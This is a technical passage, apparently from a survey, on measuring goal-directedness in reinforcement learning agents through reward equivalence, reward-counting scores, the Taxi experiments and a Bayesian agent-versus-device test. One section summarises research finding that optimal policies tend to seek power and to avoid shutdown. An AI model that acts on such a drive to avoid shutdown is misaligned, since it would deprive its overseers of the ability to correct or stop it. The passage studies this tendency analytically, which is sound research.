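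STARC (short for Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that also removes S′-redistribution, which EPIC doesn't. One of its canonical forms starts with a fixed policy π, such as random movement, and uses that policy's value function as the potential:

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′)].

Here the expectation is over the next state S′. In the maze, this spreads the value of a random walk over every cell, producing a table of irregular numbers that depend on where the walls are.

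Another STARC option picks the member with the smallest norm, a measure of the rewards' overall size. Skalse and colleagues prove that there is always exactly one such member when the norm is based on a weighted sum of squares. But a reward with a small norm doesn't necessarily have a short description. In the four-door example, the smallest reward equivalent to (1, 0, 0, 0) under shaping is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25). Its sum of squares is 0.75 instead of 1, but the language of whole numbers from 0 to 15 can't express it.

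Canonical forms are therefore better for recognising duplicates than for measuring length. An estimator could put its candidate rewards into canonical form, merge the ones that match and assign each group a length based on its shortest member or total weight. Every STARC distance between two rewards is 0 exactly when they rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues also tested how well the distances predict regret, the return an agent loses by optimising the wrong reward. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards in random 32-state environments, the correlation with regret was 0.86 for a STARC distance and 0.78 for EPIC.

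Matching rewards is harder when the analyst can only sample transitions. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it as 0.90, although the true distance was 0. The estimates still ranked the shaped copy closest, with the other rewards they tested at 1.26 to 1.71. But an estimator that merged only rewards with an estimated distance near 0 would have counted the shaped copy as a separate goal.

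### The same behaviour in one environment only

Two rewards can be equivalent in one environment and not in another. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards on a three-by-three grid, one that marks out a path and one that puts a penalty of −4 beside the route. If moves always work as intended, both rewards have the same optimal policy. If the agent sometimes slips, the second reward makes it take a lower-reward route to avoid the risk of slipping into the penalty. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, so EPIC distinguishes them even when they have the same optimal policy.

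Redistribution can produce much larger differences. In the maze, a reward could give 100 for passing through a particular wall. No agent can do that, so this reward is equivalent to the plain goal reward in every sense in the table until someone removes the wall. Skalse and colleagues show that, for any reward and any second environment in which some actions have different outcome probabilities, redistribution in the first environment can give those actions any average reward in the second. The proof solves two linear equations, one fixing the average reward in the first environment and the other setting it in the second. These always have a common solution because the two sets of probabilities differ.

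Shaping is safer because it preserves the optimal policies under every transition rule, provided the agent uses the discount factor the shaping was built for. If an agent with a discount of 0.99 receives the distance-shaped maze reward, which was built for a discount of 0.9, then from ten moves away it earns less than 16 by walking to the goal and 100 by pushing against a wall forever.

A score from a single environment therefore applies to a whole class of rewards, which may favour different behaviour in another environment. In the four-door example, 14,400 rewards make door A the single best choice. If door A is locked, 4,200 of them favour door B, 4,200 favour C, 4,200 favour D and the other 1,800 have ties for the best remaining door. An agent that always picked door A gets the same compression gain whichever of these rewards it has. The gain is a fair measure of how well the goal "door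 A" describes the agent's past choices, but it can't be used to predict what the agent would do if door A were locked.

A length penalty will still select one of these rewards if it is the shortest to write in the chosen language. The prediction for the locked door then depends on the language, because the agent's behaviour fits all of these rewards equally well.

Ignoring transitions that can't happen in the observed environment has advantages. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on transitions outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate. The paper's own canonical form therefore uses the environment's transition rule, as STARC's does. This is reasonable for describing behaviour in one environment. To predict behaviour in another, an analyst can use that environment's transition rule instead.

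Even within one environment, an agent's moves may not cover the states where two rewards differ. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that matched the true one except near a distant spot, where it was higher than at the real goal. When they compared the two rewards on an expert's moves, the distance between them was almost zero, because the expert never went near that spot. But agents trained on Mirage had an average return of about −30, compared with −5 for agents trained on the true reward.

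The most direct remedy is to observe the agent in several environments and require one reward to explain all of its behaviour. The analyst counts the code length of the reward once and adds the code lengths of the moves in every environment. If door A is locked and the agent picks B, that single choice favours rewards that rank B next over those that rank C next by 5.2 bits, given an error rate of 0.05 now split between two wrong doors. This is easy with simulated agents, because the analyst can move walls and lock doors. The environments have to differ in ways that separate the candidate goals, though. A hundred mazes in which door A is always open would leave the same 14,400 rewards as candidates.

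## Counting the reward functions that make a policy optimal

In the four-door example, 14,400 of the 65,536 possible rewards make door A the single best choice. A count like this can measure goal-directedness. Xu and Rivera call a policy goal-directed if optimising a randomly chosen reward is more likely to produce that policy than choosing every action at random is. This test doesn't require finding the agent's reward or writing it down.

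### Three ways to draw a policy

The method draws policies in three ways:

- **Random actions.** Pick an action at random in every state.
- **Dense rewards.** Give every transition (or every state) a random reward between −1 and 1, and take a policy that is optimal for the result.
- **Sparse rewards.** Pick a random number k between 1 and the number of transitions, give random rewards to k randomly chosen transitions and zero to the others, and take an optimal policy.

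If several policies are optimal for a reward, the draw picks one of them at random. When the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so the actions are random.

The score of a policy π is a ratio of two probabilities:

G(π) = P(π | random rewards) / P(π | random actions).

A score of 1 means that random rewards produce the policy as often as random actions do. The rewards in the numerator can be dense or sparse. Xu and Rivera also divide the policy's probability under sparse rewards by its probability under dense ones, to test whether a policy that is optimal for some reward function tends to be optimal for sparse ones in particular. For imperfect agents, such as those whose training stopped early, they also sample a tolerance ε and accept any policy whose return is within ε of the best.

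The base-2 logarithm of the score is a compression gain:

log₂ G(π) = −log₂ P(π | random actions) − [−log₂ P(π | random rewards)].

The first term is the length of a plain table of actions, and the second is the length of the policy in a code based on random rewards. In the 64-cell maze, the table takes 126 bits. If the random reward is always a single goal cell, each of the 64 resulting policies has probability 1/64 and takes 6 bits, so the gain is again 120 bits.

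With richer rewards, the second term sums the probabilities of all rewards that produce the policy, so the score corresponds to the total evidence rather than to the best single reward.

### Turning the ratio into a classification problem

Estimating the numerator directly works only in tiny environments. With 10 states and 4 actions there are about a million policies, so most would turn up rarely or never in 10,000 draws. A very small change in the rewards can also change which policies are optimal. If two routes to the same place are equally good, slightly raising a reward on one makes every policy that takes the other suboptimal.

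Xu and Rivera therefore estimate the reverse probability. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin and draws a policy from random rewards if it lands heads and from random actions if it lands tails. Let p be the probability that the coin landed heads, given the policy. By Bayes' theorem,

p = ½ P(π | rewards) / [½ P(π | rewards) + ½ P(π | actions)].

The halves cancel. The probability of tails, 1 − p, has the same denominator, with P(π | actions) in the numerator. Dividing one by the other removes the denominator and leaves

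p / (1 − p) = P(π | rewards) / P(π | actions) = G(π).

An analyst can thus draw many policies of each kind, label them, and train a classifier to tell them apart. A new policy's score is the odds the classifier gives it. Xu and Rivera plot the natural logarithm of these odds, which is the compression gain in nats.

The trick has a limited range. To report the maze's 120 bits, a classifier would need an output within 2^(−120) of 1. With 5,000 training policies of each kind, the data can hardly support odds above a few thousand to one, or about 12 bits. Xu and Rivera foresee outputs crowding near 0 and 1, and suggest splitting the comparison into smaller steps:

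P(π | sparse) / P(π | actions) = [P(π | sparse) / P(π | dense)] × [P(π | dense) / P(π | actions)].

The two gains add when measured in bits. A proposed intermediate draw first gives each state a random value, then picks a reward consistent with those values, and takes an optimal policy for that reward.

A classifier may also be given only a summary of the policy, such as how often the agent stays where it is. Its odds then measure how common that summary is under one draw relative to the other, so very different policies with the same summary get the same score.

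### Two states, worked exactly

The smallest interesting case has two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and move. There are four policies, and choosing actions at random produces each with probability 1/4.

Suppose first that the reward depends only on the state. If A has the higher reward, the optimal policy is to stay in A and move from B. If B has the higher reward, the optimal policy is to stay in B and move from A. Each case has probability 1/2, and a tie has probability zero. These two policies therefore each score (1/2)/(1/4) = 2, a gain of 1 bit. For either of them, the ideal classifier outputs p = (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3, which gives odds of 2 to 1, matching the score. The other two policies, always staying and always moving, score zero.

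The result changes if the rewards belong to transitions, so that there are four independent random numbers instead of two. Rescale them to lie between 0 and 1, and let c be the reward for leaving A and d the reward for leaving B. Pacing is optimal if staying in A pays less than (c + γd)/(1 + γ) and staying in B pays less than (d + γc)/(1 + γ). The two staying rewards are uniform and independent, so the probability of both is the average of the product of these two expressions:

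[(1 + γ²)/4 + 2γ/3] / (1 + γ)².

At a discount factor of 0.9, this is 0.292. Staying put in both states is optimal only if the two staying rewards are nearly equal, since otherwise moving once and collecting the higher one forever gives a larger return. This policy is optimal with probability 11/380, or 0.029. By symmetry, the two settling policies split the remaining probability equally.

| Policy | Probability, state rewards | Gain | Probability, transition rewards | Gain |
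|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle in A | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.340 | 0.44 bits |
| Settle in B | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.340 | 0.44 bits |
| Pace between them | 0 | minus infinity | 0.292 | 0.22 bits |
| Stay put in both | 0 | minus infinity | 0.029 | −3.1 bits |

An agent that paces back and forth looks as aimless as possible with state rewards but mildly goal-directed with transition rewards. Xu and Rivera use transition rewards in some experiments and state rewards in others, so scores from the two sets aren't comparable.

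The score also depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and with transition rewards each of the four policies has probability 1/4, so every gain is zero. The four-door choice gives the same result because each door is equally likely to have the highest reward. The score can detect a goal only if the agent's choices in different states have to be consistent with one another. Xu and Rivera argue loosely that short-sighted policies tend to score low, and this calculation supports their claim in the extreme case of γ = 0.

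### Sparsity as a substitute for simplicity

Dense random rewards do not favor simple goals. Xu and Rivera use sparse rewards to favor them, reasoning that rewards for a few transitions are simpler to specify than rewards for all transitions.

The sparse draw defines a code for rewards. In a process with 40 transitions, encoding k, the number of rewarded transitions, takes log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits. If k is 1, identifying the transition takes another 5.3 bits, and giving its reward to 8 bits of precision brings the total to about 19 bits. Rewarding all 40 transitions takes about 325 bits. This code is a variant of the sparse-list language and has the same weakness, which is that a reward covering every transition takes many bits even if a one-line rule generates it.

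Suppose an open eight-by-eight room is coloured like a chessboard, with the exit in the top right corner. An agent moves up from black cells and right from white ones until it reaches a wall, then follows the wall to the exit. A one-line reward function explains this policy by giving 1 at the exit and a tiny bonus for moving up from a black cell or right from a white one. But this function rewards a move in every cell, so the sparse draw almost never produces it. If the only reward is for being at the exit, up and right are equally good in 49 cells. The draw then picks the staircase policy with probability 1 in 2^49, the same as for any particular policy whose 49 moves were decided by coin tosses, although the colour rule can be written in very few bits and the coin tosses take 49.

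The sparse draw rewards about half of the transitions on average, so it isn't very sparse. Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024), in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, considered always setting k to 1, but most policies aren't optimal for any reward that sparse and would score zero. They were unsure which choice was most principled. Xu and Rivera suggest that some notion of compressibility could eventually replace sparsity.

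### Random processes with ten states

In their first experiment, Xu and Rivera used 10,000 randomly generated processes with 10 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Every action had a deterministic outcome, and every state had at least one self-loop, an action that led back to the same state. They solved half of the processes for random sparse rewards and assigned random policies to the other half. They then trained a logistic regression and a small neural network to tell the two kinds of policy apart.

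The classifiers received hand-made summaries of each policy. The most predictive summary was whether the policy takes self-loops. The number of states within one move of the states it visits was second, and the number of moves it makes before it starts repeating was third. Policies from random rewards took fewer self-loops and visited states with more exits. Combining the summaries raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.04, and the neural network did no better than the logistic regression.

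The self-loop result makes sense because a policy with random actions stays put in at least a quarter of the states on average, or 2.5 out of 10, while an optimal policy usually moves toward a better state and stays put only once it gets there. But a classifier that relies on self-loops would also give a high score to a policy that avoids them and otherwise acts at random.

The classifiers failed to separate sparse rewards from dense ones. Xu, Ngo and Soto had found that the two ways of drawing rewards gave nearly equal results in such small processes. In the two-state process with state rewards, the results are exactly the same. If only one state has a reward, the agent settles there if the reward is positive and in the other state if it is negative, and each outcome happens half the time.

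Xu and Rivera also tried less structured processes, with randomly drawn transition probabilities. They drew 10,000 reward functions for one such process and found the optimal policy for each. These policies were spread almost uniformly over all possible policies, with the most common one appearing only one to three times, and sparser rewards didn't change this. The score can't detect goal-directedness in such a process, because random rewards and random actions produce nearly the same distribution of policies. Randomly generated deterministic processes gave a similar but slightly weaker result.

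This is probably because when every action scatters the agent across all the states, no action leads to a much better future than another. The agent then takes the highest immediate reward in each state, as it would at γ = 0. The evidence doesn't rule out small gains, though. If these processes also had 10 states and 4 actions, and the optimal policies were confined to a tenth of the million possible ones (a gain of 3.3 bits), the most common policy in 10,000 draws would still usually appear three times.

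### The Taxi game

The second experiment used Taxi, a standard test game in which a cab picks up a passenger and drops them off. It has 500 states and 6 actions, so a table listing one action per state takes about 1,290 bits. Solving the game exactly for thousands of rewards would have taken too long, so Xu and Rivera approximated optimal policies with Q-learning, which estimates the return of each action in each state by trial and error. They trained 50 agents on sparse rewards, which covered 1 percent of the states, and 50 on dense ones.

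Xu and Rivera trained a graph neural network, which takes the layout of the game into account, to tell the two groups apart. They gave it the agents' chosen actions but not the return estimates, which were much smaller for agents trained on sparse rewards and would have revealed the group. They trained 40 such networks to average over differences between runs. With only 100 example policies of 500 actions each, the networks could easily have learned some regularity unrelated to goals, so Xu and Rivera tested them on other kinds of policies.

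Taxi's own reward is 20 for a delivery, −10 for an illegal pickup or drop-off and −1 for any other move. Agents trained on it should have been classed as sparse-reward policies, but the networks firmly classed them as dense-reward policies for anything beyond a trivial amount of training. When Xu and Rivera let the sparse training rewards cover 10 percent of the states instead of 1 percent, every group of test policies moved much closer to the sparse side, so the classification depends partly on how the analyst defines "sparse".

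They then changed 70 to 80 of each Taxi agent's 500 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. These scrambled policies fail a coherence test proposed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, which asks whether somebody could assign a value to every state, with no rewards along the way, such that each action leads to the best state available. Moving from state A to state B and back fails the test if the agent could have stayed in either, because the first move implies that B is better than A and the second implies the opposite. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* works in a similar setting, in which only the final state has any value. The scrambled agents scored almost the same as the original agents, though they should have scored much lower.

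Another version swapped each action for its neighbour in the game's numbering. In Taxi, this exchanges north with south and east with west, but an agent that stayed put still stays put. The scores again did not change. Xu and Rivera took this as strong evidence that the networks were measuring something like how often the agent stays put.

Their explanation for the Taxi agents is similar. A taxi can earn its 20 points only once per episode, whereas an agent with randomly placed sparse rewards can go to the best state and collect its reward repeatedly. The networks would then have learned that an agent with a sparse reward stops in one place, which a successful taxi never does. Consistent with this, removing half of the Taxi agents' stays made them look even more like dense-reward agents. Xu and Rivera call the explanation incomplete and the Taxi results inconclusive.

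An earlier report on the same game, *Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies*, had a different result. Its Taxi agents looked sparse until about 10,000 episodes of training, after which their rating declined, and scrambled policies scored lower, as expected. That version placed sparse rewards only on terminal states, which end the episode, as a delivery does in Taxi. This supports Xu and Rivera's explanation, but it also means that to choose the right comparison, an analyst has to know roughly what kind of goal the agent has.

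Another check went against Wentworth's test, but it may be weak evidence about the agents. Xu and Rivera measured the difference between each return estimate and the discounted best estimate in the next state. This difference should be zero if there are no rewards along the way, but it grew during training. It had to grow if the estimates started near zero, because in a fully trained agent the difference equals the reward for the move, and every move in Taxi has a nonzero reward.

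In 2024 they also fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B, an early open language model, with a loss that covered one word fragment, ten, or all of them in each text. A classifier trained on one set of maths problems could rank these models by the sparsity of their training loss when tested on another set.

### What optimal policies tend to do

The idea of counting rewards comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define the optimality probability of an action as the chance that it is optimal for a randomly drawn reward, which is the numerator of Xu and Rivera's score applied to a single action instead of a whole policy. They also define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

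POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where V* is the optimal value and the average runs over random rewards. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a terminal state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can either stay or move once to another state and stay there has a power of 2/3 at every discount factor, the average of the better of two draws.

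The results don't depend on a uniform distribution. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards to different states. If the options after going right include a copy of the options after going left, then going right is optimal for at least as many of these reassignments as going left. They prove this by pairing each reassignment that makes left strictly better with one that makes right strictly better, which they get by swapping the rewards between matching states.

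One consequence is that most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown if the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited time. Shutdown is a terminal state, which in these processes is a state that the agent can't leave and that keeps giving its reward forever. Any single terminal state is only one of the many places where the agent could end up, so most reward functions favour ending up somewhere else. Turner and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man, where being caught by a ghost leads to one final screen while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open.

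The theorems cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, though Turner and colleagues expect the conclusions to generalise. They point out that counting all reassignments equally ignores the intentions of designers, who usually try to specify a good reward. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the argument to many procedures that aren't optimal, provided that changing some parameter redirects them to different outcomes. Xu and Rivera suggest that their score measures this retargetability, but the connection is loose because the theorem concerns a procedure that takes a goal as input, which a fixed policy does not.

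An agent that shuts itself off can still have a high score, despite the result on shutdown. Suppose there are nine rooms and an off state, and from any room the agent can go directly to any other room, stay, or switch itself off. With random state rewards, the best policy is to go to the state with the highest reward and remain there. Each of the ten states has a one in ten chance of being that state, so each of the ten corresponding policies is optimal with probability 1/10. Choosing actions at random produces any given one of these policies with probability 1 in 10^9, so each scores 26.6 bits. Staying on is optimal nine times in ten only because nine of the ten policies stay on.

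The result changes if a classifier sees only where the agent ends up. Random actions lead to the off state about 30 percent of the time from any room, while random rewards lead there 10 percent of the time. An agent that heads straight for the off switch therefore scores about 1.6 bits worse than chance. The hand-made summaries in the ten-state experiment could cause the same kind of problem.

### Many rewards or one simple reward

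A policy that is optimal for a large share of rewards is also optimal for a simple one, but the converse doesn't hold. Suppose the share is one in 1,000 and rewards are tables of fixed precision. A program can solve the environment for every table and list the policies that are optimal for at least that share. If each reward has only one optimal policy, the list has at most 1,000 entries, so about 10 bits are enough to pick one, and the program can then print the first reward for which it is optimal. The program's length, apart from those bits, doesn't depend on the policy, but in a small environment it would be many times 10 bits.

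The reverse doesn't hold, and the two-state process gives a counterexample. A reward of 1 for staying and 0 for moving is about as simple as a reward can be, and its only optimal policy is to stay put in both states. Yet with transition rewards that policy scores 3.1 bits worse than chance, because a random reward almost never makes both states equally attractive. In a process made of five disconnected copies of this one, the same reward still explains an agent that always stays put, but the score falls to −15.6 bits.

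The count puts this agent far below one that acts at random, whereas Kosoy's formula would put it near zero, as it would any policy with a very short program. Neither gives the agent credit, and some readers will think that is right, since a stone also stays where it is. The scores differ because the count uses random actions as its baseline, and these are a poor description of an agent that always does the same thing. A table of actions with no goal in it could describe that agent in a few bits.

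## Comparing a goal with a goal-free model of the same behaviour

Random actions are a weak baseline for testing whether a goal explains behaviour, because most regular behaviour is easier to predict than random actions. Orseau and colleagues instead compare the goal with a model that can learn regularities without referring to goals. They describe the same behaviour both as the output of a device, which reacts to its inputs by rules, and as the choices of an agent, which optimises an objective. They then use Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability that the system is an agent.

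### The device description

The experiments take place in a small gridworld with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). The system is a triangle that can move up, down, left or right. A device's input is the kind of cell next to the triangle in the direction of its last move, which can be a wall, empty floor or one of the balloons. Six kinds of cell and four possible last moves make 24 contexts, and a deterministic device has one fixed move for each. There are 4^24 such devices, so specifying one takes 48 bits.

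Devices may also be noisy. In each context a device has some unknown probability of making each move, and Orseau and colleagues average over all possible values with equal weight. They call such a weighted average a mixture. The average works out to a simple counting rule. If the device has been in a context n times and made a particular move k of those times, the probability that it makes the same move next time is

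(k + 1)/(n + 4).

On the first visit to a context, each move has probability 1/4. If the device keeps making the same move there, the probability of that move rises to 2/5, then 3/6, then 4/7. A context that never occurs adds nothing to the code length, so a short record can take far fewer than 48 bits.

In one test, the triangle runs in circles for 25 moves. If the circle is a two-by-two square, the triangle meets one context seven times and three others six times each. The counting rule gives a probability of 1/120 to the group of seven moves and 1/84 to each group of six, so encoding all 25 moves takes ln(120 × 84³) = 18.08 nats, or about 26 bits. Treating every move as an even guess among four would take 50 bits. Orseau and colleagues report 18.01 nats, which is probably a misprint, since the posterior they report with it fits 18.08.

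### The agent description

Each agent has one of four goals, which pays a reward of 1 for reaching one balloon and 0 otherwise. Orseau and colleagues solve the gridworld for each goal to find the best moves in every cell. The agent is epsilon-greedy, and they average over all error rates from 0 to 1. For a record of T moves with m mistakes, the probability under a goal u is

P(moves | u) = 1/(T + 1) × 1/C(T, m) × ∏ 1/n_k × ∏ 1/(4 − n_k).

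Here C(T, m) is the number of ways to choose which m moves were mistakes, and n_k is the number of equally good moves available at step k. The first product runs over the best moves and the second over the mistakes. When every cell has a single best move, this reduces to the formula that gave 18.1 bits for the 40 moves in the maze.

The agent mixture, M_g, adds up these probabilities over the four goals with a weight of 1/4 each. The device mixture is M_d. Orseau and colleagues give the two mixtures equal prior weight, so

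P(agent | moves) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

The odds that the system is an agent are therefore M_g/M_d. Their natural logarithm is the device model's code length minus the agent model's, in nats. This difference is a compression gain with reactive rules as the goal-free model.

### Letting the agent change its mind

A person may set out for one place and turn towards another halfway. To allow for this, Orseau and colleagues use a switching prior, which gives the agent a probability of 1/(t + 1) of changing its goal at step t. The probability that it hasn't switched in the first t steps is

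1/2 × 2/3 × … × t/(t + 1) = 1/(t + 1),

so for an agent that never switches, the prior adds at most ln(t + 1) nats, or 4.6 nats over 100 steps. A switch at step 20 adds about 4.4 nats, of which 3.0 specify the time and 1.4 specify the new goal.

The switching prior doesn't combine well with the closed formula, so the calculation for the path with a change of goal averaged over 50 fixed error rates, spaced evenly from 0 to 1. Fifty may be too few for records of several hundred steps.

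### Six paths in the gridworld

The code lengths below are in nats, and the shorter description is the more probable one.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles, 25 moves | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Following the walls | 26.1 | 43.3 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon, 66 moves | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Changing goals on the way, with the switching prior | 64.5 | 30.3 |
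| The same path without the switching prior | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| Random moves, 100 moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The circling triangle moves so unlike an agent that its agent description is longer than uniform guessing, which takes 34.7 nats for 25 moves. For the direct route to the magenta balloon, the agent description is 6.85 nats shorter than the device description, which gives odds of about 940 to 1 in its favour, although the device description is still fairly short.

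The roundabout route takes 66 steps where 36 would do. If the 30 extra steps were all wrong moves and the moves that undid them, the agent made 15 mistakes, an error rate of 23 percent. The odds are still about 98,000 to 1 in favour of an agent. Orseau and colleagues explain that the difficulty of reaching the blue balloon makes up for the poor route.

The wall-follower can be described as wanting to avoid walls, and they find its path more agent-like than circling. But a rule that turns whenever there is a wall ahead predicts its moves much better than any of the four balloons does as a candidate goal. Avoiding walls was not a candidate, and adding it would probably not have helped much, because in most cells several moves avoid the walls equally well, so the goal would not sharply predict which one the agent makes.

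For the path with a change of goal, the result depends on the agent model. The triangle heads for one balloon and then turns towards the green one. If the agent is limited to a single goal, much of the path counts as mistakes, and the comparison favours the device by 27.7 nats, or odds of a trillion to one. With the switching prior, it favours the agent by 34.2 nats, or about 700 trillion to one. The mixture also tracks the goals as the triangle moves, though after the turn it gives the green balloon high probability only once the triangle has entered the middle corridor.

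For the random walk, the posterior is 92 percent for a device and 8 percent for an agent, but neither model describes it well. Uniform guessing takes 138.6 nats for 100 moves, less than either model. (The published counts cover only 99 of the moves, for which it takes 137.2.) The device is favoured only because fitting rules to random moves wastes 2.5 fewer nats than fitting a goal to them. If uniform guessing were a third option with equal prior weight, it would get at least 95 percent of the probability. The posterior only compares the models it includes, so an analyst should always check the code lengths too, in case all of those models are bad.

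### What the experiments leave out

Nobody trained an agent for these experiments. The experimenter chose the triangle's moves, and each path was a clear example of the behaviour it was meant to illustrate. The formulas give sensible answers on six such paths, but the results don't provide an error rate for a population of systems. Orseau and colleagues leave a comparison with human judgements of agency for later work.

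The experiments also used no length penalty on goals. The theory allows any prior over reward functions, including Solomonoff's, but the experiments gave four goals equal weight, so naming any one of them takes 1.4 nats. Choosing four balloons in advance excluded policy-copying rewards without measuring their length. A list of 64 possible goals would add at most 2.8 nats to the agent's code. The odds for the magenta path would still be at least 59 to 1, but the margin would be much smaller.

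The agents in the experiments also had complete information, and the planner had the whole map. The general theory allows an agent to start out uncertain about its environment and learn as it goes. A system that searched every corridor for a balloon it couldn't see would make many moves that look like mistakes, even though searching is sensible.

### Changing the rival

Whether the circling triangle is classified as a device or an agent depends on the device's memory of its last move. If the device's input were only the kind of cell ahead, and that cell were empty floor at every step, all 25 moves would fall in a single context, divided almost evenly among the four directions. The counting rule would give the device 37.8 nats instead of 18.1, slightly more than the agent's 37.5. The posterior would change from almost certainly a device to 59 percent an agent, though the triangle's behaviour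 would be the same.

A stronger goal-free model can reverse a verdict in the other direction. The roundabout route to the blue balloon takes 72.0 nats to encode under the agent description. The table compares this with the figures for four goal-free models, the last two of which are hypothetical.

| Goal-free model | Nats for the 66 moves | Nats saved by the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 91.5 | 19.5 |
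| Rules based on the cell ahead and the last move | 83.5 | 11.5 |
| Imitator that has learned the probability of each move in each cell | about 68.6 | about −3.4 |
| Imitator that has seen the system repeat this exact path many times | close to 0 | about −72 |

The third row assumes that the system is an epsilon-greedy agent heading for the blue balloon, and that a neural network trained on many of its earlier runs makes perfect predictions. The agent description uses about 1.4 nats to pick the balloon and about 2 more because the error rate is unknown. The network needs neither, so its code is about 3.4 nats shorter. In the last row, the system takes the same detour every time. An epsilon-greedy model treats each wrong turn as a new random error, while the imitator has learned to predict it.

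A fully trained imitator will compress an agent's behaviour at least as well as any goal does, even when the agent has a goal. The comparison is unfair because the imitator has already learned from a great deal of data about the agent, and the total code length omits the information it gained from that data. Prequential coding includes this information, since the imitator has to learn from the same moves that it encodes.

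In the 64-cell maze, let the goal-free model be a table that learns the agent's moves separately in each cell with the counting rule above, and let the agent make mistakes 5 percent of the time. After one visit to each of the 63 cells, the table has used 126 bits, compared with about 29 for the goal and the moves together. After 100 visits to each cell, the goal saves about 750 bits in total, but the saving per move has fallen from 1.5 bits to 0.12 because the table has learned nearly everything about the agent's moves. Against uniform guessing, the goal saves 1.63 bits per move however long the record is. Judged by the gain per move, the agent therefore appears to become less goal-directed with observation if the rival is a table, and to stay the same if the rival is uniform guessing.

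The two descriptions should also have the same inputs. In the gridworld, the agent's planner uses the triangle's row and column and a full map, while the device uses only one cell and one previous move. Some of the saving on the blue path comes from the planner's better information, and we can't tell from the published numbers how much comes from that and how much from the goal. A fairer device would also take the row and column as inputs. It would need many more observations to learn a rule for every cell, so it would probably do no better than the simple device on a single short path, but it would do much better on a long record.

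Orseau and colleagues also discuss an ideal rival, a Solomonoff mixture over every computable device. Because the mixture includes devices that contain a planner, the planner's length limits how much any goal can gain over it, just as it limits Kosoy's score in a computable environment. To loosen this limit, they suggest the speed prior, a computable alternative that gives less weight to devices that take longer to run. MacDermott and colleagues use a rival at the opposite extreme, a uniform baseline.

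### Whether agents and devices can be separated

A more basic objection is that the two classes may not differ at all. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) consider an observer who knows the probability of every output a system would produce after every possible history. The observer tries to interpret the system as pursuing a goal in some environment. The environment sends a success signal that the system can't see, and the system's goal is to maximise the probability that success happens at least once. The environment represents the beliefs the observer attributes to the system and doesn't have to be the real one, so the observer can choose the goal and the beliefs together.

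A system's behaviour is provably the unique best behaviour for some such environment if and only if it is deterministic. If a random policy is optimal, the deterministic policies it mixes do equally well, so it can't be the only optimum. Conversely, any deterministic system can be interpreted as believing that a single departure from its actual behaviour would make success permanently impossible, which makes that behaviour the only optimal one. A random system also has an interpretation, but it may be trivial.

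McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for testing whether a system is an agent by observing its behaviour, and cite the Bayesian test of Orseau and colleagues as an example of such a test. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), which contains the proofs, they write that their results call into question whether observing behaviour can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle.

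The theorem is a strong argument against any test that checks only whether some goal fits the behaviour, but a weaker one against a test that counts bits. The belief that any deviation is fatal takes about as many bits to state as the behaviour itself, so, like a reward that copies the policy, it compresses nothing. McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework can't determine which interpretation is better, and they suspect that explaining a real agent by such a belief would rarely be useful.

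But their doubt returns if both classes are unrestricted. The planner's length then limits the agent's lead, as it does against the Solomonoff mixture. A deterministic device's lead is also limited, because an agent can have a goal that copies the device. The agent's code is then longer than the device's by at most a short wrapper and a term for the unknown error rate. That term grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so neither description can become much shorter than the other, however long the record becomes. The doubled length penalty that Orseau and colleagues suggest breaks this symmetry, because copying a 48-bit device would then take 96 bits, but it also doubles the length of every genuine goal. In the gridworld, the choice of four balloons and 24 contexts separated agents from devices.

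McGregor and colleagues think that limits on a system's resources may help decide which interpretations are good. Their example is the absent-minded driver, who has to take the second exit from a road but can't tell the exits apart or remember having passed one. In a simple version, a driver with a fixed rule always fails, by leaving at the first exit or by never leaving. Tossing a fair coin at each exit succeeds a quarter of the time, the best a driver without memory can do. So random behaviour can be uniquely optimal for a limited system. Compression gives no evidence of the goal here, because a model with the goal predicts a coin toss at each exit, as uniform guessing does.

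### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that measuring agency always requires choices that the system itself doesn't settle. In the account they start from, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. Each property depends on a choice the observer makes, and the paper calls the four choices together a reference frame.

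A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees perfectly fits the goal "set the temperature to 20°", so an observer needs some further principle to decide whether that goal is meaningful. Occam's razor is one such principle. A length penalty is therefore part of the observer's frame of reference and doesn't make the judgement independent of it. The judgement can also depend on where the observer draws the agent's boundary. If the policy is a neural network, the observer can include the whole network in the agent or only its last few layers, and quantities such as the optimal policy can change with that choice.

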